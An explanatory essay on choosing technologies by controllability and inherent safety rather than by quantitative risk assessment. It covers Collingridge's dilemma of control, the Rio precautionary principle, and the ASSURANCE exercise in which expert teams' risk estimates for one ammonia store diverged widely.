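# Precaution through technology selection: controllable and inherently safe designs as an alternative to quantitative risk assessment

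## What does it mean to choose a technology by how well it can be controlled?

Precaution through technology selection means guarding against harm from new technologies by comparing the available designs, instead of estimating how much damage one technology will do. People who take this approach prefer designs that users can easily control, change and withdraw, or that are less hazardous to begin with. Versions of the idea come from science policy, chemical engineering and environmental regulation.

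A factory that makes a pesticide from a toxic liquid can store a large tank of the liquid on site and add safeguards, such as a second wall, leak detectors, a scrubber to clean escaping vapour, and an evacuation plan for the village downwind. Or it can change the chemistry so that it never needs the liquid. A risk analyst assessing the first plan asks how often the tank will leak, how often the detectors and the scrubber will fail at the same time, and how many people the vapour would then reach. With decent records on tanks and scrubbers, the answers may be good enough to act on. Someone who chooses by design asks instead what could happen if every safeguard failed, and how soon and at what cost the factory could drop the new chemistry if it turned out to have a fault of its own. Both questions can be answered at least partly without accident data.

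### Hazard, risk, uncertainty and ignorance

A full chemical tank is a hazard because it can cause harm, however unlikely that harm is. Risk describes possible harm by both its size and its probability. Adding a second wall and a scrubber lowers the risk but not the hazard, because the tank still holds the same amount of liquid. Changing the chemistry removes that hazard, though it may introduce another.

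People need to know a good deal before they can speak of risk in this sense. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* recounts that in 1921 the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a volume of case histories of pollutants and other dangers between 1896 and 2000, adds ignorance as a third state and gives dates for all three.

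Asbestos since 1965 is a case of risk, because doctors know which diseases the dust causes and have a sound basis for estimating their probabilities. Under uncertainty, people know what might go wrong but have no sound basis for estimating how likely it is. The volume's example is antibiotics in animal feed since 1969, which people feared would lead to resistance to those antibiotics in humans. Under ignorance, people do not know all the possible outcomes. Before 1974, nobody had proposed how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, so even a careful assessment of CFCs could not have included this effect.

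Asbestos appears twice in this scheme. For mesothelioma, a cancer the fibres cause, the agency dates the period of ignorance to before 1959. The fibres were as dangerous in 1950 as in 1970, because hazard is a property of the substance itself. Risk, uncertainty and ignorance describe what people know about the substance, so it can look safer than it is simply because nobody has yet thought to ask the right question.

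Ignorance also varies in extent. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter of the same volume, distinguishes cases where somebody in society had the relevant facts but the decision-makers did not from cases where nobody had them. Better communication can cure the first kind. For the second, the chapter recommends research and more diverse, adaptable and flexible technologies, which makes the choice of design relevant.

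Some philosophers and statisticians think the distinctions matter less than this suggests. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises Dominic Roser's argument that policy-makers almost always have some subjective probabilities and should use even poor ones if they are the best available. Roser still thinks policy-makers should follow precautionary intuitions. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* makes the opposite complaint, that Bayesian calculation can turn a judgement into a number so easily that analysts are tempted to claim a probability without a firm basis for it.

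Roser's point is strong in cases of uncertainty but weaker in cases of ignorance. A regulator in 1969 could have made a rough estimate of the probability of antibiotic resistance, which would have been better than none. An analyst in 1960 could not have assigned a probability to ozone loss from CFCs, because nobody had thought of it yet. He could have assigned one to "some harm that nobody has thought of", but it would have had to be the same for every chemical unless he had a reason to raise or lower it for a particular one.

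### What the Rio principle leaves open

The precautionary principle, the best-known rule for acting without full knowledge, grew out of German environmental law in the 1970s. In June 1992, governments adopted a widely used wording of it as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under this wording, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as ..." cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

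Suppose there is some evidence, well short of proof, that the factory's toxic liquid does lasting damage to groundwater. Under Principle 15 the government may not cite the missing proof as its reason to wait, but the principle leaves open which measure it should take. The government could pay for monitoring wells, order a thicker wall, move the village, ban the pesticide or require the new chemistry, and each of these is a measure against environmental degradation. The words "cost-effective" don't settle the choice, because to rank measures by how much harm they prevent per pound, the government needs to know how much harm each would prevent, and the case is precautionary because it lacks that knowledge.

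The wording also leaves open how much evidence of a threat is needed before the rule applies. The European Environment Agency points out that standards of proof range from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law, and calls the choice among them a political decision. A stronger version of the principle, which environmentalists drew up at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. But it doesn't help a regulator choose between two proposals when no one can prove either safe.

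Technology selection is one way to fill the gap. *Framing 'fracking'* quotes Andy Stirling, a researcher on science policy at the University of Sussex, who describes precaution as "a general discipline in technological choice" and wants it to direct attention to alternatives. The seventh of the European Environment Agency's twelve lessons similarly recommends comparing a range of options for meeting a need and promoting technologies that are robust, diverse and adaptable, so that surprises do less harm. This agreement is weaker support than it would be if the two sources were independent. The agency acknowledges that the initial framing for its lessons came from a European research project on technological risk, for which it cites Stirling's work. The editors then tested and elaborated that framing against the case histories.

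### The dilemma of control

The standard reason for attending to the choice of design early, when people know least about what a technology will do, comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar who worked on the social control of technology from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change it. They can seldom do both at once. While a technology is young, they can change it easily but know too little about its social effects to justify interfering. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge called this the dilemma of control.

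Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the depletion of a non-renewable fuel or the changes in social life. Today these effects are well known, but the car has become very hard to change. He called the 1908 situation the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the present one its "control horn".

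People did worry about cars at the time. In Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905), an officer of the British motoring associations said the dust cars raised was the main cause of feeling against them. According to Commercial Motor's *Royal conclusions*, the commission recommended a limit of 12 miles an hour in towns, villages and other places that called for caution, and found that a well-built road of hard stone gave off far less dust than a bad one. These were sensible responses to the harms people could see, but they had no bearing on leaded petrol.

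The second half of the dilemma comes from what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies and habits grow to depend on a successful technology, so changing it means changing them too. A town that has spread out around the car can't give up the car without rearranging where people live, shop and work.

Collingridge's dilemma is false if it means that control always fails. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues this from some forty years of environmental regulation. New technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms. A new engine may surprise its makers in many ways, but chemists already know what its exhaust gases do, and regulators already have ways to limit them. Control tends to arrive late and then catch up, as when industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. The article even counts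 nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the strongest instance of his dilemma, as a success of risk management. It compares about 4,000 projected early cancer deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone.

This refutes the fatalist reading, but with two large exceptions. The first, acknowledged in the article itself, is that catching up works only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime. The second is CFCs, which caused harm through an unfamiliar mechanism. A count of deaths also doesn't capture everything Collingridge meant by a mistake, since a country can run its reactors safely and still be committed to a source of power it no longer wants and can't cheaply abandon.

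### Judging the option instead of its consequences

Collingridge proposed a response to the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the arguments he built on it. As Croy reconstructs those arguments, most people who tried to escape the dilemma worked on the first horn by looking for better predictions. Collingridge thought this was hopeless for a really new technology, and he turned to the second horn. He argued that if the way a technology develops makes mistakes expensive to correct, people should use the choice they have early on to pick a technology whose mistakes can still be corrected cheaply later.

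Choosing a technology by how well it can be controlled is attractive because it relies on knowledge people can get before the technology is used. Engineers and chemists can find out in advance how long a system takes to build, how much money its owners can't recover once they have spent it, and how long a substance lasts outdoors, whereas nobody in 1908 could say what the car would do to cities. Collingridge wrote that "Flexibility is thus to be judged from the system itself", without any information about how the system will interact with its surroundings.

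The European Environment Agency gives the clearest example, using three groups of industrial chemicals: halocarbons (which include CFCs), polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) and the petrol additive MTBE. All were artificial and novel, enough was known at the outset about their persistence, and they would readily spread through the whole environment. The editors argue that people could have deduced from these facts alone, without having heard of the ozone layer, that if a problem ever appeared, it and the chemical would take many years to go away. Persistence is also the sort of property that could have changed the 1960 analyst's number for harms nobody had thought of. However, the editors are writing with hindsight and from a collection of cases that went wrong. A regulator can't learn from such a collection how many persistent, widely spread substances have done no damage, so she can't use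 it to work out how often a rule against persistence would raise a false alarm.

Croy's deeper objection is that people who are truly ignorant have no reason to prefer the flexible option to any other and might as well draw lots. Flexibility costs money, and someone can justify the expense only by predicting that the mistakes will be bad enough to be worth insuring against, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. The argument seems right as a matter of logic.

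Ignorance is rarely so complete, though. Genus and Stirling suggest that experience of a class of similar decisions might supply the missing knowledge, even when working knowledge of the new technology is lacking. A government weighing a new persistent chemical doesn't know what it will do, but does know what has happened with some earlier ones. So the selector still predicts, only much more coarsely than the risk analyst, and the method is only as good as the classes it relies on. Croy's own compromise is milder than Collingridge's rule. Under it, developers should make sure that at least some of the options they pursue, though not necessarily all, are easy to correct.

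### Two preferences that can pull apart

So far "better design" has covered two different preferences. The first is for technologies that people can correct after discovering a mistake. Collingridge's criteria, such as controllability and flexibility, serve this preference. The second is for technologies with less potential to cause harm in the first place. Chemical engineers who practise inherently safer design follow it when they remove a dangerous substance instead of adding equipment to contain it. The factory's new chemistry is an example.

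Often one option is both less hazardous and easier to correct if it proves a mistake, as when a factory replaces a toxic liquid with water and could switch back within a month. But the two preferences can conflict, as they did with CFCs. The European Environment Agency describes CFCs as relatively inert under normal conditions and "less conventionally hazardous than the substances they replaced", so anyone trying to reduce the hazards recognised at the time would have picked them. Someone who wanted to be able to correct a mistake would have hesitated, because the gas leaks from machines all over the world, lasts for many years and cannot be recovered. An older, more poisonous coolant does its harm near the leaking machine, where people are likely to notice, and the owner can stop using it.

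CFCs were never low in hazard, because they could always destroy ozone. A preference for low-hazard technology is weak in such cases, since people can reduce only the hazards they have thought of. A preference for correctable technology gives some protection against unforeseen hazards, provided that somebody notices the harm and that it builds up slowly enough for the correction to matter.

The tank does not meet that condition. The decision to use it is quite easy to reverse, since its owners can drain it next week if they change their minds, but that will not help the village if the tank bursts tonight.

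## Why not rely on quantitative risk assessment?

The village downwind depends on the safeguards around the factory's tank for as long as the tank is full. Analysts usually assess how well such safeguards work through quantitative risk assessment, in which they estimate the probability and size of harm from accidents they have identified in advance. Europe's Seveso directives, named after a 1976 chemical accident in Italy, require firms that handle listed dangerous substances to give the authorities a risk analysis, as Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou explain in *ASSURANCE* (2000). Some countries want the analysis to include probabilities, while others look only at how bad the possible accidents would be.

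### From a list of accidents to a number

Analysts begin by listing what could go wrong. Some start from a bad outcome, such as a large leak, and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Others start from a single fault, such as a stuck valve, and work out what would follow. Others go through the plant with a checklist based on past accidents.

They then estimate how often each accident will happen. Serious accidents are too rare at any one plant to count, so analysts break each one down into smaller failures that do have records. Suppose that somebody starts to overfill the factory's tank once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm should go off, but it fails 1 time in 100. An operator who checks the gauge by eye should also notice, but misses it 1 time in 10. The tank then overflows

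0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year,

or once in 10,000 years.

This multiplication is correct only if the alarm and the operator fail independently of each other. Suppose instead that in 1% of overfills a single event, such as a power cut, silences the alarm and also keeps the operator away from the gauge. In the other 99% both fail together 1 time in 1,000, as before. The tank now overflows

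0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0011 times a year,

which is about eleven times the first answer, or once in roughly 900 years. Nearly all the risk now comes from the power cut, so more safeguards of the same kind hardly help. A third one that fails 1 time in 10 would have cut the first answer by 90%. If the power cut disables it too, it cuts the second answer by about 8%.

The analyst can't estimate the 1% from the factory's own records. With one overfill every ten years, a power cut would coincide with an overfill about once in a thousand years, so the analyst has to take the figure from other plants or rely on judgement.

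Next, the analysts model the consequences of a release. They calculate how much liquid escapes before someone closes a valve, how much of it turns to vapour, how far the wind carries the vapour before it thins out, and what share of people die at each dose. Suppose the wind blows towards a certain house 1 time in 10, and a person living there would then have a 1 in 20 chance of dying. Multiplying these chances by the first frequency gives 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 in a million a year. Analysts call this the individual risk, the yearly probability that an accident at the plant kills someone who stays at that spot day and night.

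The last step is to compare the result with a threshold. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) sets out the Dutch criteria, which allowed an individual risk of 1 in a million a year for new plants and 10 in a million for existing ones. On the first calculation, a new tank passes comfortably. With the power cut included, the risk at the house is 5.5 in a million, so a new tank fails but an existing one still passes. A further Dutch limit applied to accidents that kill many people at once. It allowed accidents that kill *N* people or more at most 0.001/*N*² times a year, so the limit for 100 or more deaths was a hundred times lower than for 10 or more.

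### How far expert teams differ about one plant

An analyst has to choose so many figures that two competent teams can assess the same plant and reach different answers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, tested this in an exercise it coordinated from 1988 to 1990, in which 11 teams from several countries analysed the same ammonia installation. CORDIS, the Commission's research database, lists a sea terminal, a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, a pipeline and some pressurised storage. Markert and colleagues report "very large differences" in the results, but the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail.

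To trace them, the centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory ran a second exercise, ASSURANCE, from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams, including government safety experts, consultants and a university department, analysed a real ammonia store with much the same layout. They visited it once, worked from the same documents and could ask the staff questions. The organisers disguised the location and invented a denser population around it so that differences between the teams would show up. Each team first analysed the store by its own methods, then assessed a common set of accidents. Six teams estimated how often accidents would happen, while the seventh counted how many independent things would have to go wrong to cause one.

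Some of the first estimates differed by a factor of more than 10,000, partly because of misunderstandings. For one 10-inch pipe, one team had counted 10 metres of pipe and others 800 or 900. Some teams assumed the pipe was in use all year, and one assumed 20 hours. The organisers fixed the lengths, hours and numbers of deliveries, and asked the teams to calculate again. The table uses Lauridsen and colleagues' figures to show the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after this step.

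| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 8-inch feed pipe leaks badly | 42 | 26 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that common assumptions reduced the gaps to a factor of roughly 10 to 100, except for the truck's unloading arm. But in their own figures, the gap for the ship's arm stayed at a factor of about 600, and the gap for the truck's tank grew twentyfold because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one.

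The truck's arm shows how estimates can still differ when everyone has the same facts. Analysts have general records of arms that snap, but none of trucks that move off while still connected or of badly fitted flanges. One team guessed the frequency of these other causes, and the guesses made up most of its estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic. It may be, but leaving out a possible cause amounts to assuming that it never occurs.

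The teams also disagreed about the consequences of a given accident. For a rupture of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the whole contents would escape at once, others that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one that 40% of the roof would break. Estimates of how far away the vapour could reach a concentration that kills about 1 person in 100 ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. For a spill from a ship's tank onto water, they ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The science of such spills was unsettled, and the teams' estimates of the share of the ammonia that would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%.

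All this influenced the final results. For accidents with a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the teams' estimates of how many people would be affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team. The Dutch limit was 10, so a regulator would have rejected the plant whichever team's estimate it used. But the estimates all exceeded the limit largely because the organisers had invented a crowded neighbourhood for the plant. In a less populated area, estimates that far apart could easily fall on both sides of the limit.

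The exercise probably overstates the disagreement in ordinary practice, because analysts usually have more time with the people who run a plant. Still, most of the causes the organisers found were matters of judgement, such as which database to trust and which failures to count, and a longer visit would not settle those. Models of how ammonia spreads have not converged since then either. Slides by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2022) compare such models with measurements from real releases. Some predictions fitted well, but the predicted concentrations still varied by a factor of 10 to 100 when outliers were included.

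A regulator usually sees only one assessment, and can't tell from it what another team would have found. Lauridsen and colleagues describe an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

### States of knowledge and the power to choose the question

The ASSURANCE teams at least agreed on what they were looking for, a cloud of ammonia that could kill people. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, argues that regulators use risk assessment far outside such cases. Risk assessment needs good knowledge of both what could happen and how likely it is, so it does not suit uncertainty or ignorance. Stirling adds a third state, ambiguity, in which the likelihoods may be clear but people disagree about which outcomes matter and how to compare them. If one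 design for the factory kills the fish in the river every twenty years and another injures a worker every ten, better accident records would not settle which design is worse.

Stirling concludes that a regulator who forces all of this into one figure is less scientific than one who admits that no such figure exists. His claim that it is irrational to assert a single scale of value for a society whose members hold different values seems too strong, because an analyst can run the same assessment with several sets of weights and see whether the preferred option changes, which it often won't. His main point still holds, since regulators who publish only one total hide a choice that other people would have made differently. Verdonck, Souren and colleagues (2007), in *Improving Uncertainty Analysis in European Union Risk Assessment of Chemicals*, similarly complain that the ratios European regulators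 used to judge chemicals create "a false sense of certainty".

Stirling also thinks the hidden choices tend to favour whoever is already established. Every assessment depends on choices about which harms count, which alternatives to consider and how much evidence is enough. All sides try to get their own choices accepted, he says, but established industries are in the best position to succeed. He cites asbestos, lead in petrol, tobacco and many pesticides as cases in which interested parties used scientific uncertainty to their advantage.

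ASSURANCE supports the first half of this argument. If teams with no stake in the plant can reach results that differ a thousandfold, a company can choose defensible assumptions that bring its plant under the limit without lying. Companies often have this opportunity because they supply the analysis and the inspector only reviews it. In the Joint Research Centre's third exercise, which Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini describe in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (2007), national teams likewise reviewed an operator's existing study from an inspector's point of view instead of producing their own. But ASSURANCE can't show that errors generally favour industry. Stirling bases that claim on histories of harm, which, like the European Environment Agency's, cover only cases that went wrong.

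Ignorance is the hardest state for risk assessors to deal with. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) requires every assessment by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to state clearly which sources of uncertainty the assessors have identified and how these affect the conclusion. But Arnim von Gleich, a German researcher who has his own method for judging technologies by their properties, found that EFSA's uncertainty guidance expressly excludes unknown unknowns, the possibilities that nobody has thought of. EFSA's reason is that "Since these are unknown, they cannot be either quantified or described". It leaves them to the officials who act on the assessment, and suggests that they might treat a novel issue differently from one with a long history of research.

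EFSA is more candid than assessors who never mention the gap, but officials still receive a carefully qualified figure for the listed harms and almost no help with any others. They have to decide whether this product is more likely than most to cause unexpected harm, and the people best placed to advise them have said that question is outside their job.

### What the numbers are good for

ASSURANCE also contains some of the best evidence in favour of risk assessment. The organisers could discover why the teams disagreed about the 10-inch pipe only because each team had written down a length in metres and a number of hours. Once they knew, the gap shrank from 20,000 to 6. If the teams had only called the pipe safe or unsafe, the organisers would not have known where to look. Words caused confusion because the teams meant different things by "catastrophic" and "likely".

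Teams that disagree about how often accidents happen may still agree about which ones happen most. In the first round, all six teams that estimated frequencies ranked the bursting of a truck's tank as the least frequent accident, and four of the six ranked an accident involving the ship's unloading arm as the most frequent. A manager who can afford only one improvement needs this ranking more than the exact frequencies.

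The seventh team, which had only counted the things that would have to go wrong, nearly reversed the order. It ranked an accident involving the truck's tank among the most likely and one involving the ship's arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that the team had counted the barriers against each accident without considering how strong each barrier was. This result is a reason for caution about choosing between technologies by their visible features, since one barrier that almost never fails can protect better than three that often do.

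Leaving out probabilities doesn't get rid of disagreement either. French planners set safety distances by the reach of a bad accident, whatever its frequency. For a burst pressurised tank, the teams' figures would have given a zone of anything from 570 to 3,800 metres. The distance at which individual risk falls to 1 in a million, which Dutch planners used for new plants, ran only from 820 to 1,676 metres. (At 10 in a million, the Dutch limit for existing plants, it ran from 125 to 1,310, so the advantage is not a general one.)

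Quantitative risk assessment also makes it harder for officials to decide arbitrarily. If an authority rejects one company's plant at a risk of 2 in a million and approves a rival's at 5 in a million, the first company can cite both figures and demand an explanation. Officials who apply precaution case by case have more room for favouritism. Stirling accepts that governments can invoke precaution for other ends, such as protecting national industries from foreign competition, but adds that people can manipulate any other principle too, including those behind risk assessment. He is right, but outsiders can at least check a published threshold and calculation.

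### Does precaution forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that strict precaution can't guide decisions. If a rule forbids whatever might do serious harm until someone proves it safe, it forbids every option, including inaction. The factory's tank might burst, the new chemistry might have an undiscovered fault, and if the factory closes, farmers might lose a harvest or turn to a worse pesticide. Sunstein thinks people believe the rule guides them only because they focus on one of these dangers and forget the others.

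Stirling disagrees. He says that precaution "applies symmetrically to all decision alternatives", including doing nothing and business as usual. He thinks that demanding caution about one option but not about its alternatives misuses the principle and may damage health or the environment. He also denies that precaution has to mean a ban.

This is a good defence of precaution as a way of comparing options, but it gives up the strict rule that Sunstein attacked. When every option is suspected of causing harm, a regulator needs some way to judge which is worse. In technology selection, she can compare the tank, the new chemistry and closure on criteria such as how much toxic material is on site, how long it lasts once it escapes and how quickly the owners could stop using it, without first proving any option safe. She can still choose badly, for instance by approving a substitute that moves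 the danger from the village to the workers.

### Where each method applies

If the factory has decided to keep the tank, risk assessment is a good way to decide how to protect it. Alarms and valves are familiar, other plants have records of how they fail, and the liquid's effects on people are well known. An analyst comparing a second alarm with a second operator will use the same overfill rate and wind conditions for both, so an error in either has little effect on the comparison. Stirling also considers risk assessment suitable for familiar systems like this one.

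Quantitative risk assessment is weaker for deciding whether the tank is safe enough, because that decision depends on the absolute figure. If the estimate is within a factor of 100 of the limit, another competent team might well have put it on the other side. A regulator can reasonably accept this uncertainty when the worst accident would be small and local, but when it could destroy the village, she has reason to ask whether the factory needs the liquid at all.

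Mistakes no longer cancel out when engineers compare the tank with the new chemistry. They have had decades to learn how tanks fail but little time to study the new process, so their list of its possible accidents is probably less complete. The new process may get a lower risk estimate just because its list is shorter. It therefore makes sense to give more weight to what chemists can establish about the process itself. But the new process will also contain ordinary pumps and pipes, whose failure records are as good there as anywhere else. Ignoring those records would repeat the mistake of the team that counted barriers without asking how strong they were.

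## How does screening for controllability and flexibility work?

Collingridge designed his scheme for decisions without failure records to draw on, such as whether to adopt the factory's new chemistry. As Croy explains, he followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people can only find out where a decision is wrong, not show that it is right. Collingridge therefore advised them to assume that they may be mistaken, and to ask how soon they would notice and what it would cost to change course.

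### What a mistake costs

Collingridge called a decision corrigible if people can discover and correct a mistake in it, both quickly and cheaply. Four quantities determine how corrigible it is. Suppose the factory adopts the new chemistry and one of the ingredients slowly eats into the pipes. The monitoring cost is what the owners spend to discover this, say £5,000 for each inspection. The error cost is what they lose while the mistake lasts, say £50,000 a month in spoiled product. The response time runs from when they notice the mistake until the remedy takes effect, say six months to order and fit better pipes. The control cost is the price of the remedy, say £300,000.

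With one inspection a year, the fault can last 12 months before anyone finds it and 6 more before the new pipes are in. The mistake then costs up to

18 × £50,000 + £300,000 = £1.2 million.

With monthly inspections, the fault lasts 7 months at most and costs up to £650,000. Monthly inspections therefore save up to £550,000, which is more than the owners would save if the new pipes were free. But the extra inspections cost £55,000 a year, so if the fault takes ten years to appear, they will have used up the whole saving.

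Collingridge used the term "control cost" in two ways. Genus and Stirling cite his definition, the cost of applying a remedy, by which a decision that is easy to control has a low control cost. But in a passage that Croy quotes, he says that controllability usually comes with "high control costs", by which he seems to mean the cost of making mistakes correctable in the first place. A higher cost of the second kind often means a lower cost of the first. For example, pipes that bolt together may cost more at the start but less to replace later.

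Often nobody knows in advance what a remedy would cost. In that case, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because their owners lose less by abandoning them.

### Easy to correct, easy to control, options open

Collingridge thought people could follow his advice in three equivalent ways. They could make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, or keep their options open. If the factory can go back to its old chemistry within a month, its decision meets all three descriptions.

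The three also do not always occur together. A country that keeps its coal plants in reserve while it builds nuclear reactors keeps an option open, but this does not make the reactors easier to alter. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge distinguished corrigibility from controllability. Corrigibility is how easily people can fix a particular error, whereas controllability also includes how well society can steer a technology's overall course. If a carmaker can recall a model with bad brakes within a few weeks, the design is corrigible, but the recall does not help a town that wants fewer cars.

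He also recommended choices that are insensitive to error. People can find and correct a mistake in such a choice quickly, and a wrong choice costs little more than the right one. For example, a household choosing between two similar electricity tariffs may well pick the more expensive one, but it will pay only slightly more.

This definition combines how easily a thing breaks with how easily people can restore it, two properties that *Big Is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2017) treats separately. A resettable fuse breaks easily but someone can restore it at once, while a diamond is hard to break but nobody can mend it. A town on a flood plain may have to choose between a concrete wall that would keep out most floods but take years to rebuild, and cheap huts that would wash away often but go up again in a week.

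### Judging the system without its surroundings

To support his claim that people can judge flexibility from the system alone, Collingridge imagined a controller steering a system through its surroundings. The controller receives signals about how the system is behaving and makes adjustments, each of which takes time to work. If he has to choose between two systems, he can compare only the systems themselves, because their pay-offs depend on surroundings he can't predict. Similarly, a captain choosing a ship for uncharted water doesn't know where the rocks are, but he can find out in harbour how quickly each ship turns and stops.

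Ansar and colleagues borrow a similar view from the writer Nassim Taleb, who thinks it is much easier to detect that something is fragile than to predict the event that will break it. Taleb excuses people for failing to foresee a tsunami, but not for building something that a tsunami would destroy.

People can measure how quickly a technology can be changed, but whether that is quick enough depends on how early they will notice a hazard, which they can't know before the technology is in use. Weaknesses can also be hidden in the system itself, and Ansar and colleagues expect this to be normal in systems that experts design. They give the example of a $125 million Mars orbiter that NASA lost in 1999 because one engineering team used metric units and another used imperial ones. An inspector who knew the orbiter's exact size, cost and building time could still have missed this mistake.

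*Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) objects that designers need some foresight to make a technology flexible. Pipes that bolt together don't help if the fault is in the reaction vessel. The paper adds that some dangers come from what a technology is for. A large quantum computer might break the codes that now protect communications, and being able to adapt the machine would not fully remove that danger. Its owner may be able to switch it off in a second, but that would not undo the harm to a bank whose messages had already been read.

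The objection is strong against flexibility in particular parts but weaker against general features such as price and building time, which affect how hard it is to correct almost any fault.

### Four warning signs

Collingridge used four features as signs of an inflexible technology: a long lead time, large units, high capital intensity and dependence on special infrastructure. A long lead time delays the discovery of faults that appear only in use and may delay the replacement by just as long. If one large unit does all the work, its owners can't switch part of it off while they try something else. The owners of a capital-intensive project spend most of the money before they learn anything from running it, so stopping saves little. Special infrastructure, such as a pipeline for a single chemical, may be useless for any other purpose.

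Improving one sign can worsen another. Ansar and colleagues observe that a manager who wants to finish a software project sooner may have to hire more programmers, which raises the capital cost. The manager can't judge from the signs alone whether finishing sooner is worth the extra capital.

Collingridge applied the signs to nuclear power, system-built high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Nuclear power shows all four signs. A reactor takes years to build, incurs most of its cost before it sells any electricity, and needs special plants to make its fuel and handle its waste. Something as ordinary as a flat can also be inflexible. If a council learns that tenants dislike living on the fifteenth floor, it can't reduce the height of the tower, and if the builder's system has a weak joint, every block of that type has it.

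A large irrigation scheme may deliver no water until the dam and main canals are ready. By then the money has been spent and the canals determine which land farmers can water. NASA's shuttle program relied on a few craft of one basic design, so a serious fault in one was a reason to ground them all. According to Genus and Stirling, scale may make such technologies cheaper to run, but it makes them slow and expensive to correct if the decision to build them was wrong.

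Ansar and colleagues studied 245 big dams and concluded that big capital investments fail to deliver the efficiency their planners promise. This supports Collingridge's suspicion of large schemes, though a sample of big dams cannot by itself show how small schemes would have done in the same places. They do not deny that economies of scale exist, but argue that big projects are so exposed to surprises during their long construction and use that the losses can outweigh the savings.

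Nuclear power also supplies a counterargument. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes nuclear power's good safety record partly to the fact that most of the danger lies at a few sites run by technically competent organisations. Inspectors can watch each site closely, and the operators can learn from one another's accidents. Large units may thus make mistakes easier to notice, even though they make them harder to correct. Collingridge's signs do not account for this easier detection.

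The signs also don't show whether a decision is likely to be mistaken. A city's sewers take years to build, cost a great deal at the start and serve no other purpose, yet few cities regret building them. Collingridge's four cases don't help to separate good decisions from mistaken ones because all of them, like the European Environment Agency's, caused trouble.

Official advisers have nevertheless adopted nearly the same list. Smith and van Zwanenberg, researchers at the STEPS Centre, report that Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution proposed indicators of inflexibility for new technologies such as nanomaterials. The indicators include long lead times, capital intensity, large production units and major infrastructure. These suit power stations better than nanomaterials. A small, cheap workshop could coat clothing with nanoparticles and stop the next day, but nobody could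 collect the particles that had already washed into rivers. A regulator who screened nanomaterials by these four indicators alone could repeat the mistake made with CFCs.

Some software also shows these signs. Collingridge and Margetts examined the computerisation of Britain's social security system and argued that large government computing projects can meet the criteria for inflexible technology. Although a line of code is quick to change, a government can't easily go back once it has moved all its claimants' records into a new system.

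### How technologies become hard to change

The four signs describe a technology at the time people choose it, but entrenchment can make even a small, cheap technology hard to change later. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009) lists what builds up around a successful technology: investments, infrastructure, institutional commitments, routines and users' habits. Its example is the QWERTY keyboard, which was designed for mechanical typewriters and is still used on computers. A keyboard is small, cheap and quick to make, so it would have passed Collingridge's screening easily, but it is hard to change because so many people have learned to type on it.

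Smith and van Zwanenberg note that entrenchment is often part of what makes a technology succeed, since people come to depend on things they find useful. So a regulator can't simply forbid entrenchment, but she can try to slow it, for example by keeping an older alternative in production until the new technology has been in use for some years.

Collingridge thought competition made it harder to consider alternatives to a technology. Firms or countries that compete over a technology may all come to see it as the future and concentrate on improving it. A firm that pauses to ask whether the approach is a mistake risks falling behind. Competition can still produce variety, as is usually assumed, but the variety may all be within one technology. For example, competing carmakers offer hundreds of models without giving a town any more choice about whether to depend on cars.

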